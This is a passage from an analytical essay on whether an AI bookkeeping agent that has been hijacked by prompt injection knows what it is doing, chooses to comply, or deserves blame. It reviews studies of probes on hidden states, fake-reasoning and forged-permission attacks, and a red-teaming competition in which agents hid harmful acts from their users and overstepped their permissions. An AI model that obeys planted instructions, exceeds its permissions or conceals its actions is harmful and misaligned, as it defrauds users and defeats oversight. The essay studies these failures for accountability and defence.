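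This reply seems good as far as prevention goes. If an AI agent pays a false invoice, the developer can retrain the model and the deployer can withdraw it, and neither needs to believe that this punishes anything. But punishment also expresses public condemnation, which retraining does not. Slabe would direct the condemnation at the company. A conviction affects its shareholders and officers, and a court could order the company to withdraw a model or reform its procedures.

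Others worry that if software can be at fault, the people behind it will escape blame. Mukherjee and Chang review a long debate about making AI systems legal persons. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for the damage they caused. European advisory bodies rejected the idea, partly because companies could use this status to avoid liability. For example, a company could assign its riskiest work to an electronic person that had no money to pay damages.

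Companies can also escape responsibility when everyone agrees that the machine is not an actor. After a fatal accident involving a self-driving Uber test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Giving an agent duties without personhood avoids the worst of this problem. The bookkeeping agent cannot own money or appear in court, so a finding that it fell short helps the firm only in a claim against a company. O'Keefe and colleagues say explicitly that an AI agent's duties should not reduce those of its developer and user. There is still an informal risk that a deployer will tell its customers "the AI made a mistake" as if that settled the matter, just as employers sometimes blame junior clerks.

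### What "intent" means for a model

Many legal duties depend on a state of mind. Nobody has settled what words such as "intend" and "know" mean for a language model, so a critic can argue that an AI agent cannot breach those duties.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the law could adopt a practical definition of intent. On one philosophical account, intent is largely a disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it, and software can have such a disposition whether or not it has feelings. Courts cannot observe a human defendant's mind either, so they infer intent from behaviour and circumstances. For AI agents, they could consider the user's instructions, the developer's training methods, the model's written reasoning and perhaps measurements of its internal workings.

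In a hijacking, however, these kinds of evidence conflict. The accounts manager's instructions suggest that the bookkeeping agent intended to pay the firm's suppliers, while its payment call suggests that it intended to pay the attacker.

Deciding what an agent knows is equally awkward. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a possible rule that an AI agent "knows" any information someone has put into it while it is running. Under that rule, the bookkeeping agent would know every line of every email it had read, including details that had no effect on what it did, though an employer wouldn't normally assume that a clerk knew every detail in a full inbox.

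As a fallback, O'Keefe and colleagues drop the state of mind and look only at the conduct. An AI agent would commit a modified version of an offence, which they mark with an asterisk, if it did the prohibited thing when a reasonable person in its position would have expected the harm. This is enough for judging an AI agent but not for blame, because it removes the part of the offence that makes people blameworthy.

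### Technology as a proxy for human intent

A more basic objection is that technology only carries out what some person intends. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reports this as the conventional view. On this view, an automated system can be responsible for a bad outcome only in the sense that a part was faulty or the design was poor.

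In a hijacking, the AI agent receives instructions from two people who want different things. Calling it a proxy for human intent does not explain why it served the stranger rather than the accounts manager.

Burgess thinks the conventional view fits AI agents less and less well, because their parts may belong to several owners, none of whom directly determines what the whole system does. He analyses them with Promise Theory, a method for describing systems made of independent parts. Its basic rule is that each part can make promises only about its own behaviour. Burgess concludes that responsibility lies with whoever receives something and decides what to do with it, just as a catcher decides whether to catch a thrown ball.

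In the bookkeeping service, the model does not have to follow the email, the deployer's software does not have to carry out the model's suggestion, and the payment tool can reject the request. Burgess holds the AI agent's owner ultimately responsible. Burgess's approach helps identify where someone could have stopped the payment. It works less well as a theory of blame, because it seems to make fraud victims responsible for believing the fraud, whereas the doctrine of innocent agency blames the deceiver.

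Burgess also imagines that society might treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. The middle stage is a helpful model for holding agents to a standard of conduct, because parents correct a six-year-old's behaviour long before any court would convict the child.

### The four versions, judged by the clerk's standard

In version (a), a competent clerk would also have paid, so the AI agent met the standard.

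In version (b), a competent clerk would check the new account with the supplier before paying. The AI agent may be unable to phone the supplier, but it could hold the payment and ask the accounts manager, so it falls short of the standard if it pays without asking. If the deployer gave it no way to hold a payment or ask a question, more of the fault is the deployer's.

The actor view adds most to the other two in version (d). An honest clerk would refuse to forge an invoice whether a stranger or the accounts manager asked, so it does not matter whether the AI agent was deceived about who was asking. The standard also covers the forged document, even though the AI agent had permission to create it. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build in this kind of refusal.

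Version (c) would look worst for a human, because a clerk who noted the conflict in writing and then paid might be part of the fraud. The same note from a model is harder to interpret. O'Keefe and colleagues caution that it is unclear how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produces its actions. If the reasoning is accurate, the AI agent recognised the conflict and paid anyway. If it is not, the note may be no better evidence of what the agent recognised than a note written by someone else.

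## Does a hijacked agent know whose instruction it is following?

The deceived porter is the thief's instrument, but if he knows whose trunk he is carrying, he has joined in the theft. Similarly, the bookkeeping agent that paid the €40,000 may have taken the email for an instruction from the accounts manager, or it may have registered that a stranger wrote it and paid anyway. The difference would not help the attacker in court, but it affects whether "instrument" fairly describes the agent and what its developer should try to fix.

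Because a model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence, researchers have started to examine the computation inside the model.

### How researchers read a model's internal states

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. At every layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer uses to compute its own. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They collect hidden states from many examples and label each one, for instance 1 if the model has just read an injection and 0 if it has not. They then look for a set of weights w and a constant b so that the score

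z = w · h + b

is high when the hidden state h has the label 1 and low when it has the label 0. The probe leaves the model unchanged. It only tests whether a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers can separate the two groups.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen example labelled 1 higher than a randomly chosen example labelled 0, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

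A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what the researchers intended. If all the user messages in the training data are questions and all the tool outputs are web pages, a probe for "user text" may detect questions instead.

### Text that sounds like the user

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, designed their probes to avoid this problem. They took ordinary passages from the web and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and its reply. Because the words were the same for every role, the probes could learn only how the markers changed the hidden states. The researchers then used the probes on real conversations to measure "Userness", the probability, according to a probe, that a piece of text is the user's.

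In the four models tested, a user's message inside tool-output markers had a Userness between 76% and 88%. It would have been near zero if the models tracked the markers. The probability of tool output, the correct answer, never went above 20%. Similarly, a probe still classified text in the style of a model's own reasoning as reasoning when the researchers removed the markers or replaced them with a user's. The models seem to infer who is speaking mainly from the text's style.

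To see whether this matters for hijacking, Ye and colleagues had an AI agent summarise web pages that contained an instruction to send a private file to a stranger. The instruction never changed, but the researchers wrote 212 framings for it, some of which claimed that it came from the user. They sampled 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the Userness of the instruction. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% of the time in the highest. The relationship held even among framings that made the same claim about who was speaking.

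This is a correlation, so a framing could raise both Userness and compliance for some separate reason. A related experiment comes closer to showing a cause. Researchers planted text that imitated a model's reasoning and argued for granting a harmful request. When they rephrased the text to keep the argument but not the imitation, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones.

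These results make the hijacked agent look like the deceived porter. They also make versions (a) and (b) of the payment harder to tell apart. In version (b), a person reading the stream could see that the email is from a third party. But if the model goes by style, an email written like an accounts manager's could affect it much as a successful forgery would, even though it is labeled as coming from the mailbox.

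### Signs that the model has registered an attack

A second group, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), seems to have found the opposite in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They studied eight open-weight models, whose developers publish the models' internal numbers. The largest had 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran the models as agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, and trained probes on the hidden state just before the model began its reply. They labelled an example positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the model then obeyed it.

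The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and standing instructions absent from the probe's training data. Probes also worked on two models that had completed only the first stage of training and had not yet been taught to act as assistants. Models seem to acquire whatever the probes detect during that first stage, when they are trained on large amounts of text.

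In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath challenged this way of testing probes in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In AgentDojo, injections tend to arrive at predictable points in a conversation and make the tool output longer. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths, with no access to the model's internals, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Testing on new tasks doesn't expose this shortcut, because the new tasks have the same pattern.

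They therefore compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. Probes trained by Dong and colleagues' method flagged most of the clean twins, with a median of 80% across six models in applications the probes had been trained on. The probes also flagged nearly all the harmless notices that the researchers had formatted to look like attacks.

The probes still usually gave the real attack a higher score than its clean twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones. When Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, these figures rose to 0.98 and 0.92, and false alarms fell sharply. So the hidden states carry information about injections, but the original scores are poor evidence of how much.

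It is also unclear what this information represents. Dong and colleagues tested 128 possible descriptions of what their probes had picked up. They asked each model whether a description was true and compared its answers with the probe's scores. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A model could detect such a directive in the planted email without detecting that the accounts manager had never approved the payment.

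### The gap between registering and acting

Dong and colleagues use the term "knowledge–action gap" for the difference between what the probes detect and what the models do. They studied this gap in 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. Another language model then read Qwen3-8B's reasoning and what it did next.

| What happened in the turn | Turns | Share |
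|---|---|---|
| The reasoning never considered the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| The reasoning recognised the risk, but the model did not act on it effectively | 298 | 47.0% |
| The reasoning rejected the instruction and the action was safe | 140 | 22.1% |

The largest group resembles version (c), in which the model notes the conflict and pays anyway. However, Qwen3-8B is a weak model and was the easiest of the eight to hijack, and the researchers chose the settings where attacks worked best. The shares are therefore limited evidence of how often a stronger model would behave this way.

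The researchers then used the probe as a defense. Whenever its score passed a threshold, their software started the model's reasoning with a short reminder that the model had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On the hardest settings, this cut the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the model did its ordinary tasks about as well as before.

Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had the knowledge and needed help using it. But the added sentences supplied the knowledge the model was supposed to have already. A clerk who stops a payment after a colleague says "that email is a fraud" may have suspected it all along or may have had no idea. When the researchers added the sentences on every turn, regardless of the probe, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time. The warning itself therefore seems to account for most of the protection,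 while the probe mainly prevents unnecessary warnings when there is no attack.

Where the warning appears also matters. The success rate was still 18.2% with a reminder attached to each tool output. Placement may matter because a model gives more weight to text that looks like its own reasoning, as Ye and colleagues' results suggest, but the two warnings also differed in wording.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (September 2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues looked inside the network for the gap. They gave models the role of a customer service assistant and told them to ignore it. When a model complied, the researchers reran it with its hidden state at one layer replaced by the average from runs in which it had refused. If the model now refused, that layer had some influence over the outcome.

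In the main 36-layer test model, a probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions starting at the first layer. Replacing the hidden state had little effect up to layer 18, but replacing it at layer 24 turned compliance into refusal about nine times in ten, far more often than random changes of the same size did. The most influential layer was also a late one in the other four models.

All the layers run in turn each time the model produces a token, so even if the model knows early and decides late, both happen within a single step, with no chance to reconsider in between. Wen and colleagues also found that layer 24 passes on a signal that earlier layers have built up, and they describe the layer as a point of leverage rather than the place where the model makes the decision.

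Most of their attacks came directly from the user, which makes them closer to jailbreaks than to the planted email. When they tested AI agents that read poisoned tool outputs, replacing the hidden state at a single position worked no better than a random change. The effect was also much weaker in a model that wrote out its reasoning first. The bookkeeping agent may well both read poisoned tool outputs and write out its reasoning first.

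Yu, Xing and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different test in *Readable Before Actionable* (2026). They gave models the same command either as an order to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. A probe could distinguish the two uses (AUROC 0.92), even when the researchers reversed the formatting clues in its training data. In one model, changing the part of the hidden state that encodes this difference at layers 8 to 16 never altered which tool the model chose, but changing it at layers 18 to 22 usually did.

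They had more success with AI agents than Wen and colleagues did. They paired runs in which an agent was hijacked with runs of the same task in which it resisted. When they copied a late hidden state from a hijacked run into a resisting one, the attack succeeded 65% of the time. They may have had more success because they matched the runs more closely. However, copying a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, so this experiment doesn't show that the agent's view of who was speaking caused the attacks to succeed.

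### Whether the findings conflict

Ye and colleagues write that to a model, sounding like a role "is indistinguishable from being one". On a strong reading, this implies that no probe should be able to detect a well-disguised injection, but some probes can.

But Ye and colleagues' probes measured which role a stretch of text resembles, while Dong and colleagues' probes measured whether the latest tool output contained an injection. A model can represent the planted email both as an instruction that arrived with the mail and as something the accounts manager would say. Similarly, a person on the phone with a skilled impersonator can notice the unfamiliar number and still respond to the familiar voice.

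In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work for the security company Operant AI, compared several methods on the same attacks using two open-weight models. They tested how well each method separated attacks from harmless text, with separate tests for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. They adapted the role probe to measure how much planted text resembled system instructions rather than a user's. They also tested PIShield, a detector trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones.

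| Method (AUROC) | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe, adapted from Ye and colleagues | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe, adapted from Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield was better at detecting the attacks that failed, and the other two were better at detecting those that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that there are two kinds of awareness. In "recognition awareness", the model represents an instruction as suspicious, which may help it refuse. In "influence awareness", the instruction is already shaping the response.

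If they are right, the exposure probe may partly detect that an attack is starting to work, rather than that the model has recognised it. That would weaken the case for calling the probe's signal knowledge. It would also mean that the model only faintly recognised many successful attacks, as the role-confusion account predicts. The evidence is early, though. The attacks differed in wording and type as well as in outcome, and the researchers had to adapt some of the methods to a common test.

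The findings are compatible if role confusion is a matter of degree. A model can detect that something is odd about an email and still give it much of the authority of a user's request. The findings do rule out the claims that every hijacked agent is completely fooled and that every one clearly recognizes the instruction as a stranger's.

### Whether readable information is knowledge

A probe's ability to read something in a model does not show that the model knows it. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple filter that looked only at which words appeared in the tool output. On AgentDojo's attacks, it could tell an attack from its clean counterpart at least as well as their best probe. Nobody would say that the filter knew about the attack. Much of the information was already in the text, so some of it would be expected to survive in the hidden states.

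People can also respond to something without knowing it's there. Suppose an eye tracker shows that a clerk's gaze rested a little longer on a misspelled supplier name, but the clerk never noticed the mistake. Something in the clerk's visual system responded to the misspelling, but an employer who saw the recording still wouldn't say that the clerk knew the invoice was false.

One reasonable test of knowledge is whether the clerk could have used the information, for example by mentioning it when asked or considering it when deciding whether to pay. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar distinction in Claude. It reports a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report on and use in reasoning. Most of Claude's processing does not involve them. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced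 the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Claude was still using the information that the text was Spanish to write, but it could no longer report that information or reason with it.

Anthropic also gives an example of prompt injection, in which Claude read search results written to manipulate it and the patterns for "injection" and "fake" became active. These are among the patterns Claude can report on, so this is better evidence of knowledge than a probe's score. But it is only one example, and it does not show a model recognising an attack and then obeying it.

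It is also rare evidence from a closed model. Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of the models that most companies use, so nearly all published probe results come from open-weight models, many of them small. Ye and colleagues tricked several of OpenAI's closed models with imitation reasoning, but could observe only their behavior. The developers of closed models could find out more, and according to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs probes for prompt injection on the tool outputs that its models read in many of its products.

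### Knowledge, wilful blindness and negligence

Criminal law has several ways to describe a person who should not have gone ahead. One is actual knowledge, which means being aware that a fact is true. For the bookkeeping agent, the important fact is that nobody entitled to approve the payment had done so. A high score on an exposure probe is far from showing that the agent knew this, because the score may reflect only that an instruction appeared in an unusual place.

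The turns in which Qwen3-8B wrote about the risk but did not act on it come closer to showing knowledge. If a clerk wrote "this looks like an attempt to redirect our money" and then paid, a jury could easily infer that the clerk knew. If the clerk wrote only that the email might be a problem, lawyers would more likely call the payment reckless, meaning that the clerk consciously took an unjustified risk. Both inferences assume that the note reflects what the writer was thinking. Whether this holds for a model depends on how it comes to comply as it reasons.

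Wilful blindness applies to people who suspect the truth and make sure not to learn it. In *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe the fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A typical example is a driver who is paid far too much to deliver a sealed suitcase and refuses to look inside for fear of finding drugs.

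The turns in which the probe raised an alarm but the reasoning never mentioned the risk do not establish wilful blindness. Failing to think about something is different from deciding not to find out, and none of these experiments shows a model avoiding a check so that it can remain ignorant. The concept of wilful blindness fits companies better. A deployer that suspected its AI agent was obeying strangers, and switched off a working monitor to avoid having proof, would be behaving much like the driver.

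Negligence requires only a failure to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed, not awareness. Probe results can help establish it by showing that the model had taken in information that could have led it to stop. But a court would rarely need them. If a filter can identify the planted email from its words alone, the warning signs were in the text, and a judge can see them without looking inside the model.

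## Does a hijacked agent choose to comply?

Suppose a clerk reads a fraudulent email in the morning and makes the payment it requests in the afternoon. Before paying, the clerk could have compared the account number with last month's invoice, asked a colleague or had second thoughts. If the clerk knows what the payment is and makes it anyway, English law treats it as a free, deliberate and informed act. The evidence from hidden states bears on whether a hijacked agent is informed. Whether its act is free and deliberate depends on what happens between reading the planted email and writing the payment call.

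At one extreme, reading the email might automatically make the model comply. At the other, the model might weigh the email against the accounts manager's request and could follow either one.

### Replaying the moment of reading

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tried to find out when the outcome becomes fixed. They took recorded runs from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Dong and colleagues had used, and replayed each run up to the step where the AI agent first read an injection, so that the conversation, mailbox and bank account were exactly as they had been. From there they let the agent continue several separate times, usually four or eight, and counted how often it complied.

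The reruns can differ because a language model only gives a probability to each possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. For each starting point s, let p(s) be the probability that the agent complies, and let ȳ be the compliance rate over all starting points. The share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the starting point is

V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ).

If half of the planted emails make the agent pay in every rerun and the other half never do, V is 1, and which email the agent reads determines whether it pays. If every email makes the agent pay in half of the reruns, V is 0, and knowing which email the agent read doesn't help predict whether it will pay in a particular run.

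For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the share of starting points with mixed results rose from 7% to 28%. The two modes normally use different sampling settings, but changing only those settings made almost no difference in the banking tasks, so the reasoning itself seems to have kept the outcome undecided for longer.

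| Model and tasks | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning | V without reasoning | V with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four sets of tasks | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and workplace chat | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
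| SmolLM3-3B, banking and workplace chat | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Reasoning made the two Qwen models harder to hijack, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash easier to hijack and raised the success rate of attacks on Nemotron from 6% to 51%. Time to think apparently helps some models stop themselves but lets others talk themselves into complying. Most of these models are small, and all the tests come from one benchmark. A newer model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, complied in only 1 of 120 reruns, which left almost no cases of compliance to study.

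V also measures when the outcome is settled, not how. An honest clerk would refuse a bribe in every replay, and most people would still say that the clerk chose to refuse. A high V therefore shows that the outcome was nearly settled by the time the model had read the email, but it doesn't show that the agent made no choice.

### What the reasoning contributes

A model's written reasoning might only rationalize an outcome that is already fixed. To test this, Jia and colleagues took starting points that had led to different outcomes, cut the reasoning off partway through, and had the model continue from there four times. If the reasoning had no effect, the position of the cut would not change the results.

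In the banking tasks, what Qwen3-8B had already written in its reasoning changed what it did next. The first 30% of the reasoning determined 36% of the variation in the outcome that remained after the model read the email. The first half determined 55%, and the first 70% determined 62%. Probes on the hidden states could not predict the outcome any earlier than simple classifiers that used only the words, which counts against the idea that the model had secretly decided at the start.

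The effect of reasoning also depended on the kind of attack. AgentDojo's standard attack presents the instruction as a message from the user, so the model seems to face two requests from the same person. Another attack tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. On the banking tasks, reasoning lowered V by 0.25 under the first attack and by 0.06 under the second, although the model wrote about as much in both cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model deliberates when two requests conflict and both look legitimate, but they did not test this explanation directly.

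Something like deliberation therefore seems to occur in at least some models. However, a model that notices an injection may still either comply or resist. In the banking cases with mixed results, most of the runs that ended in compliance discussed the injection early in the reasoning, and so did nearly half of the runs that ended in resistance.

The reasoning can also determine the outcome without containing anything like a reason for it. In one run, the planted text was a request to change a password. The first half of the model's reasoning was about finding last month's bill, and in it the model concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. That half never mentioned a password, yet the model changed the password in that run and in all four continuations from the halfway point. A similar note from a clerk would not show that the clerk had considered the request, let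 alone decided to grant it.

SmolLM3 produced the closest match to version (c) of the payment. In one run, it wrote that the planted request had nothing to do with its task, then transferred money to the attacker in its next call. That contradiction would look damning in a human, but in SmolLM3 it may reflect poor control rather than a decision to help the attacker. The model behaved erratically in general, with mixed results from 46% of its starting points when it did not reason.

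### What hijacked agents write before they act

Open conflict of this kind is rare. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) sorted the hijacked runs of another model, Qwen-2.5-14B, by searching the model's text for telltale words. In 66.1% of these runs the model complied with no sign of hesitation. In 10.9% it presented the planted instruction as part of the user's task, and in 6.2% it objected, with words such as "suspicious", and then complied. This search would miss any doubt the model expressed in other words.

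Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe a "latent hesitation" in hijacked models, based on a measure called entropy. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and about 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Entropy was higher in hijacked runs than in runs where the agent stuck to its task, but this can reflect uncertainty about how to word a sentence rather than about whether to pay. The gap also widened as the runs went on, often after the model had already complied, so "hesitation" seems too strong a word for it.

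In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed persuasive text on copies of popular websites and counted an attack as successful if the AI agent clicked a planted button or link. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 25% of runs on average. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted a fake policy notice and reasoned that it had to click to read the reviews its user wanted. In another, DeepSeek-R1 mistook a planted button for the way to open an email. Neither model weighed the user's interests against the attacker's, because both treated the click as part of the user's task. GPT-5 clicked in one run without writing any reasoning, although the planted text included an instruction to be brief.

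Agents that resist an injected instruction may not be choosing to either. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes "principled rejection", in which the model recognises an instruction as illegitimate and declines it, from "incidental bypass", in which the instruction fits the current task so badly that the model never takes it up. A clerk looking for Tuesday's meetings might likewise skip over a request to forward a file without judging it. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models over 41,824 attack runs, found explicit refusal was rare. Many safe outcomes may therefore be no better evidence of an agent's character than harmful ones are.

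### Persuasion by plausible reasons

The case for a real choice should be strongest in version (b), where the planted text gives the model reasons to pay. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this kind of persuasion on an email assistant in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. The user had asked only for a summary or something similar, but the assistant's standing instructions let it send emails when appropriate. An attacking model wrote an email intended to make the assistant send a reply, and another model scored the result. The attacker then revised the email until it succeeded or ran out of attempts.

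In one experiment, the attacker could send the agent arguments by email but was not allowed to forge the user's words or invent a permission. It could argue, for example, that delay would hurt the user or that assistants normally handle such matters. These emails rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. However, the attacker often broke the rules by claiming that the user had already agreed, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the experiment as an illustration, not as a measurement.

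In one run where the attacker kept to the rules, the email was from a conference organiser who wanted confirmation that the user would chair a panel. The assistant at first only summarised the email. In response to later versions it offered to send a confirmation if the user wished, and in response to the eighth it sent one. The attacker was searching for a version of the email that would work, which is different from wearing down someone's resolve, even though the sequence looks like a person gradually giving way.

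The arguments may also explain less of the success rate than they appear to. In a separate experiment without an attacker, a colleague forwarded the assistant two requests together, one it was allowed to carry out and one that required emailing an outsider without permission. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised email in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that exceeds its permissions this often without an attacker may not need much persuading. Ye and colleagues' finding that absurd reasons could work about as well as plausible ones also suggests that the arguments mattered less.

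But if the bookkeeping agent did pay because it found the supplier's story convincing, its decision would be deliberate but not informed, like the deceived porter's, because the supplier had not changed banks. The conference case is different because everything in the organiser's email could have been true. The assistant's mistake was to go beyond what its user had asked for, and a human assistant who did the same could not blame deception.

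Forged permission was much more effective than argument. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let the attacker invent earlier messages from the user, as in version (a), the attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of cases. The assistant did not obey everything that carried the user's name, however. In one case it declined because the forged message covered routine matters and the request concerned a formal audit record. It complied after the attacker rewrote the forgery to cover the request. Complying was a mistake, but a careful person might have made it by the same reasoning.

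### When choosing well is not enough

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also explain why an agent may go wrong however well it chooses. Imagine two firms that receive identical emails about a supplier's new bank account. One email is genuine and the other is a fraud, and neither firm's AI agent can check anything else. Since the agents have the same information, they must pay with the same probability p. The chance of paying the fraudster and the chance of refusing the real supplier then add up to

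p + (1 − p) = 1.

An agent that pays only 10% of the time avoids most frauds but turns away 90% of genuine suppliers, and no policy can make both fraudulent payments and wrongful refusals rare.

The proof covers pairs of situations that the agent cannot tell apart, but it does not establish that such pairs exist in every service. A phone call to the supplier would distinguish the two emails, as would a question to the accounts manager if the manager knew about the change. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that agents working with little supervision will often meet claims they cannot verify, which is why they put "may" in their title. Human clerks face the same limit. An agent that had a way to check but paid without using it failed by not checking, while the quality of an agent's deliberation hardly matters if it had no way to check.

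### Why concealment looks like guilt

A clerk who pays a false invoice and then leaves the payment out of the weekly report seems to know the payment was wrong. Courts often allow juries to draw this inference, because people who believe they have done nothing wrong usually have no reason to hide what they did. If AI agents also hid what they had done, that would be some evidence they had chosen to do it.

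The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues seems to supply such evidence on a large scale. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the AI agent carried out the harmful act and its final reply passed a test scored by a language model. The test always covered concealment and sometimes also covered whether the agent gave the user a false explanation.

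Participants were competing for prizes, and an attacker scored nothing if the agent did the harm but then told its user about the strange instruction. Every successful attack therefore had to involve concealment, so the number of concealed attacks among the successes is little evidence of the agents' motives.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts by strategy and found that about 119,000 also told the agent not to mention what it was doing. An agent that obeys has followed two planted instructions, one to do harm and one to keep quiet about it. If it was deceived about the first, it was probably deceived about the second too. A porter who believes the thief owns the trunk might also agree not to mention it at the front desk, especially if the thief says it is a surprise for a guest.

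The way the judges scored concealment is also a problem. In the researchers' example, the best scores go to an agent that treats the planted instruction as legitimate and shows no sign of suspicion. An agent that never noticed the attack would score very well, so a high score for "concealing awareness" may mean that the agent had no awareness to conceal.

Even with these incentives, many harmful acts failed the second test. About 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful acts came with a reply that met the criteria, compared with about 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A reply could fail because the agent confessed, but also because it sounded hesitant or gave a vague explanation. Still, the figures do not suggest that hijacked agents are generally determined to hide what they did.

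Hiding a harmful act would be better evidence of guilt if nobody had asked the agent to hide it and attackers were not being rewarded for concealment. The researchers would also need to show that the agent reported similar acts when it had no reason to think them wrong. The competition was designed to find attacks that users would not detect, which is a sensible but different aim.

It also offers little evidence about deliberation, because the organisers turned off reasoning for most of the models. The most successful strategy, by a small margin, was to plant fake reasoning that looked like the model's own, and if that reasoning led to the harmful act, the attacker had done the deliberating.

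### Chance or choice

Dziemian and colleagues noticed that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model. Korgul and colleagues, for example, twice exposed Gemini 2.5 Flash to the same planted text in a calendar, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. In one run the model wrote that it needed to click the link to view the content, and it clicked. In the other it called the link a distraction and ignored it.

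This suggests an argument against calling the agent's compliance a choice. The model, the text and the task were the same in both runs, so only the random draw can explain why one ended badly and the other did not. The model's stated reasons do not explain the difference, because it could produce a reason for either outcome. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about human free will. If an exact replay of someone's life up to a decision could end with the opposite decision, the difference looks like luck.

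This is a good argument against the idea that each hijacking reveals a settled willingness to help attackers. It doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect on what the model does, because chance can affect the action by changing the reasoning. When Jia and colleagues restarted Qwen3-8B from 30% of the way through its reasoning, the new ending matched the original 73% of the time, rising to 84% when they restarted from 70%. Random draws seem to influence which considerations the model writes down, and those considerations then influence what it does. Human deliberation can be like this too. A clerk may remember yesterday's fraud warning at the right moment by luck, but if she then stops the payment, she has still made a decision.

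Whether an agent's behavior varies between reruns is a poor test of whether it chooses. A deployer can usually remove the randomness by setting the software to take the most probable token every time. The agent would then do much the same thing in every replay, but the setting would not have given it the ability to choose.

A better test is whether the agent's behaviour changes when the reasons change and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. The results are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to a relevant difference when it refused to treat an audit record as a routine matter. But when Korgul and colleagues tried the same 35 persuasive texts with a button and with a link, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked in 46% of the button runs and only 6% of the link runs. Whether the target is a button or a link has no bearing on whether a user would want it clicked. People are also more likely to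 press a big button, but this is usually taken as a sign that they aren't thinking carefully.

A hijacked agent can do something that resembles deliberating, but there is little evidence that it freely sides with the attacker. The randomness in its output also weakens the case for blaming it. A clerk who tossed a coin to decide whether to pay would be to blame for tossing it, but the people who configured the bookkeeping agent, not the agent itself, chose to have its words drawn at random.

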